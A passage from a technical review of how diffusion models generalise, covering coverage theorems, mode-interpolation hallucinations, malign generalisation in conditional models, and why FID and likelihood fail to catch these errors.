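| 8 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

With β = 8, halving the error in the surface takes about 6 times as much data, halving the scale of coverage takes about 1,000 times as much, and halving the error in the whole distribution takes about a million times as much. The advantage in coverage exists only if β is above 4 and the density is irregular. If the density has two derivatives, the estimate that Oko and colleagues analysed has an error of 0.24 for the same n and d*, which is smaller than the coverage scale at β = 8.

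The theorem guarantees much less about coverage than about fidelity. The fixed fraction does not depend on n, but it can be well below one, so a model could satisfy the theorem while generating some kind of face at a tenth of its true frequency, however much data it had. The amount of blurring is also fixed, so the sampler approaches a distribution other than p.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. At low noise, Shen and colleagues consider only functions that project onto a smooth surface of the right dimension passing through every training example. A network restricted in this way cannot copy training examples, so the theorem does not explain why real networks behave like this. Above the fixed noise level, the network must stay near the exact training optimum. For CIFAR-10, Bertrand and colleagues found that following the exact solution down to σ = 1.5 led to training images,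 so the fixed level would have to be higher. The surface would then need to curve very gently for projection from so far away to work.

### Gaps that should stay empty

Shen and colleagues also assume that the true density is positive everywhere on a connected surface. If some regions between training points are truly empty, filling them is a mistake. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with exactly known distributions.

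The simplest example in "Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation" has three narrow Gaussians on a line, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true distribution would almost never produce a sample near 1.5, which is ten standard deviations from the nearest centres and has a density more than 10^21 times lower than a peak. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 points nevertheless placed some of its 100 million samples between the peaks. The number of these samples fell as the training set grew. When the third peak was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between it and its neighbour.

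With 25 Gaussians on a square grid, the extra samples lay only between nearest neighbours. They still lay between nearest neighbours when the grid was turned by 45 degrees, which suggests that the pattern did not depend on the direction of the axes.

They compared the learned score with the true one and found the likely cause. At low noise, the true score changes abruptly between neighbouring peaks, and the network learned a smoother version. Chen uses the same smoothing to explain how models generate good new examples. Smoothing fills a gap whether it is an accident of sampling or a feature of the true distribution, and the result is an error only in the second case.

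Their image experiment used black and white pictures with three columns. The first could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half. A few generated pictures contained the same shape twice, which never happens in the data. Averaging training pictures doesn't easily explain this, since no training picture has a triangle in the second column. Kamb and Ganguli's theory, in which patches from different positions are recombined, explains it more directly. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also generated hands with extra or missing fingers.

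Many of these errors could be detected during sampling, because the model's estimate of the clean example fluctuated more in the last steps for impossible samples than for valid ones. By discarding samples with large fluctuations, Aithal and colleagues removed over 95% of the impossible samples in the synthetic datasets and kept 96% of the valid ones.

For photographs, it is less clear which gaps are empty. Guth and colleagues used a learned model to compute the probability of pixel-by-pixel averages of two photographs. For images of medium or high probability, mixing in even a little of a second photograph sharply lowered the probability. For two densely textured images, the probability rose slightly, because the mixture is another dense texture with lower contrast. Lowering an image's contrast raises its probability, so fading one photograph to plain grey and then fading in another never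 crosses an improbable region. By this estimate, photographs are connected, unlike the three Gaussians, but the straight line between two of them usually leaves the distribution. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate away from real images.

### New conditions

Conditional models have to fill gaps between conditions as well as between images. For example, a model that enlarges small pictures is typically trained on only one detailed image for each low-resolution input, although many would fit. Given a new input, it must still produce a suitable variety of detailed images.

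In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Kim and Lee calculate the error on new conditions of a network with a fixed random first layer. They separate the error in the average image for a condition from the error in how individual images vary around that average. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and the condition explains 80% of it, so images for one condition should have a variance of 0.2. As the network gets wider, its average becomes about as accurate as that of ridge regression, a standard linear method, but the variance of its outputs around that average falls toward zero. They call this malign generalisation.

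U-Nets trained to generate 32 by 32 pixel faces behaved similarly. Given an 8 by 8 version of a training face, the model copied that face. Given an 8 by 8 version of a new face, it generated new faces that matched the small picture but were nearly identical to one another. With 2 by 2 versions, the generated faces varied for both training and new conditions. On new conditions, the 8 by 8 model would pass a test for copying, and each of its faces might look right, but its samples would understate how uncertain the missing detail is.

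*On the Inductive Biases of Conditional Diffusion Models* (Yu, 2025) finds that networks can fill the space between training conditions in qualitatively different ways, and that architecture and capacity may influence which one they learn. With enough capacity, the networks tended toward smoothing. Away from the training data, smoothing can stop a network from acting as a true denoiser at every noise level. Its outputs at different noise levels then need not belong to any single distribution, and there is no well-defined density to compare with p. Dual score matching penalises this inconsistency only near the noisy training examples.

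### Why quality scores miss these errors

Suppose 1% of the generated images have an impossible number of fingers, and their average features lie at a distance Δ from those of the other images. They shift the overall mean by 0.01Δ, which adds only 0.0001Δ² to the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Impossible images therefore raise the FID noticeably only if they are common or their features are very different from those of the other images.

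Likelihood has a different weakness, which is that it can barely change when a model's samples get much worse. Replacing 99% of a good model's output with pure noise lowers the density of any real image by a factor of at most 100, which lengthens its code by at most 6.6 bits. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 dimensions, that is about 0.0005 bits per dimension, far less than the differences between published models. Generating two equally common classes in proportions of 10 to 90 lengthens the code even less, by about 0.00006 bits per dimension on average.

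The denoising error on unseen images shares this weakness because it also averages over noisy versions of real images, which rarely fall into the gaps. Kaiser and Kollmann cite a finding by Song and colleagues that, as models improve, they approximate the score better in regions common in training and worse outside them. Marion and Wu add that classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the effect of the condition, makes images look better but lowers their likelihood.

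The table compares what the usual tests can detect.

| Error | FID against unseen images | Likelihood on unseen images | Search for copies | Agreement of models trained on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of training images | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong proportions | partly | hardly | no | not if the models share the error |
| Rare samples in truly empty gaps | hardly | hardly | no | not if the models share the error |
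| Too little variety for a new condition | partly | partly | no | not if the models share the error |

### What a decisive measurement would need

Marion and Wu ask for a measure that distinguishes copying from generalising, works in high dimensions and has a known relation to standard divergences. Such a measure would be much easier to develop if the true distribution were known. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained diffusion model's distribution as the true one, which favours a second diffusion network. A different kind of generator would be a harder test, but it would need to give exact probabilities for its images. One option is a normalising flow, which transforms noise into images by reversible steps and gives these probabilities.

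Researchers could then train diffusion models on separate samples from the generator and calculate the divergence as an average over fresh samples:

KL(p ‖ p_D) = E[log p(x) − log p_D(x)].

The probabilities under the true distribution would be exact. The model's probabilities can be computed for the deterministic sampler, but only by a slow calculation over all noise levels. Guth and colleagues computed the probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds with their network, while the standard method took more than three hours, but their values are not exactly normalised. A model that copies its training data would have a large divergence, because it gives very little probability to fresh samples. Repeating the calculation with networks of different architectures would show whether they share a bias.

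The divergence alone would not be enough, since errors in fine texture could add hundreds of bits and hide a wrong proportion that adds less than one. Researchers would also have to count how often each kind of picture appears. The pictures of shapes that Aithal and colleagues used have eight valid combinations, each with a probability of one in eight. With 100,000 generated pictures, researchers could measure the frequency of each combination to within about 1% of its value and count every impossible picture. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the same number of samples would give a precision of only about 10%.

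For conditional models, the generator would have to supply many true images for each new condition, so that researchers could compare the variety of the model's outputs, as well as their average, with the true images. Photograph datasets almost never allow this, because they contain one image for each caption or low-resolution input.
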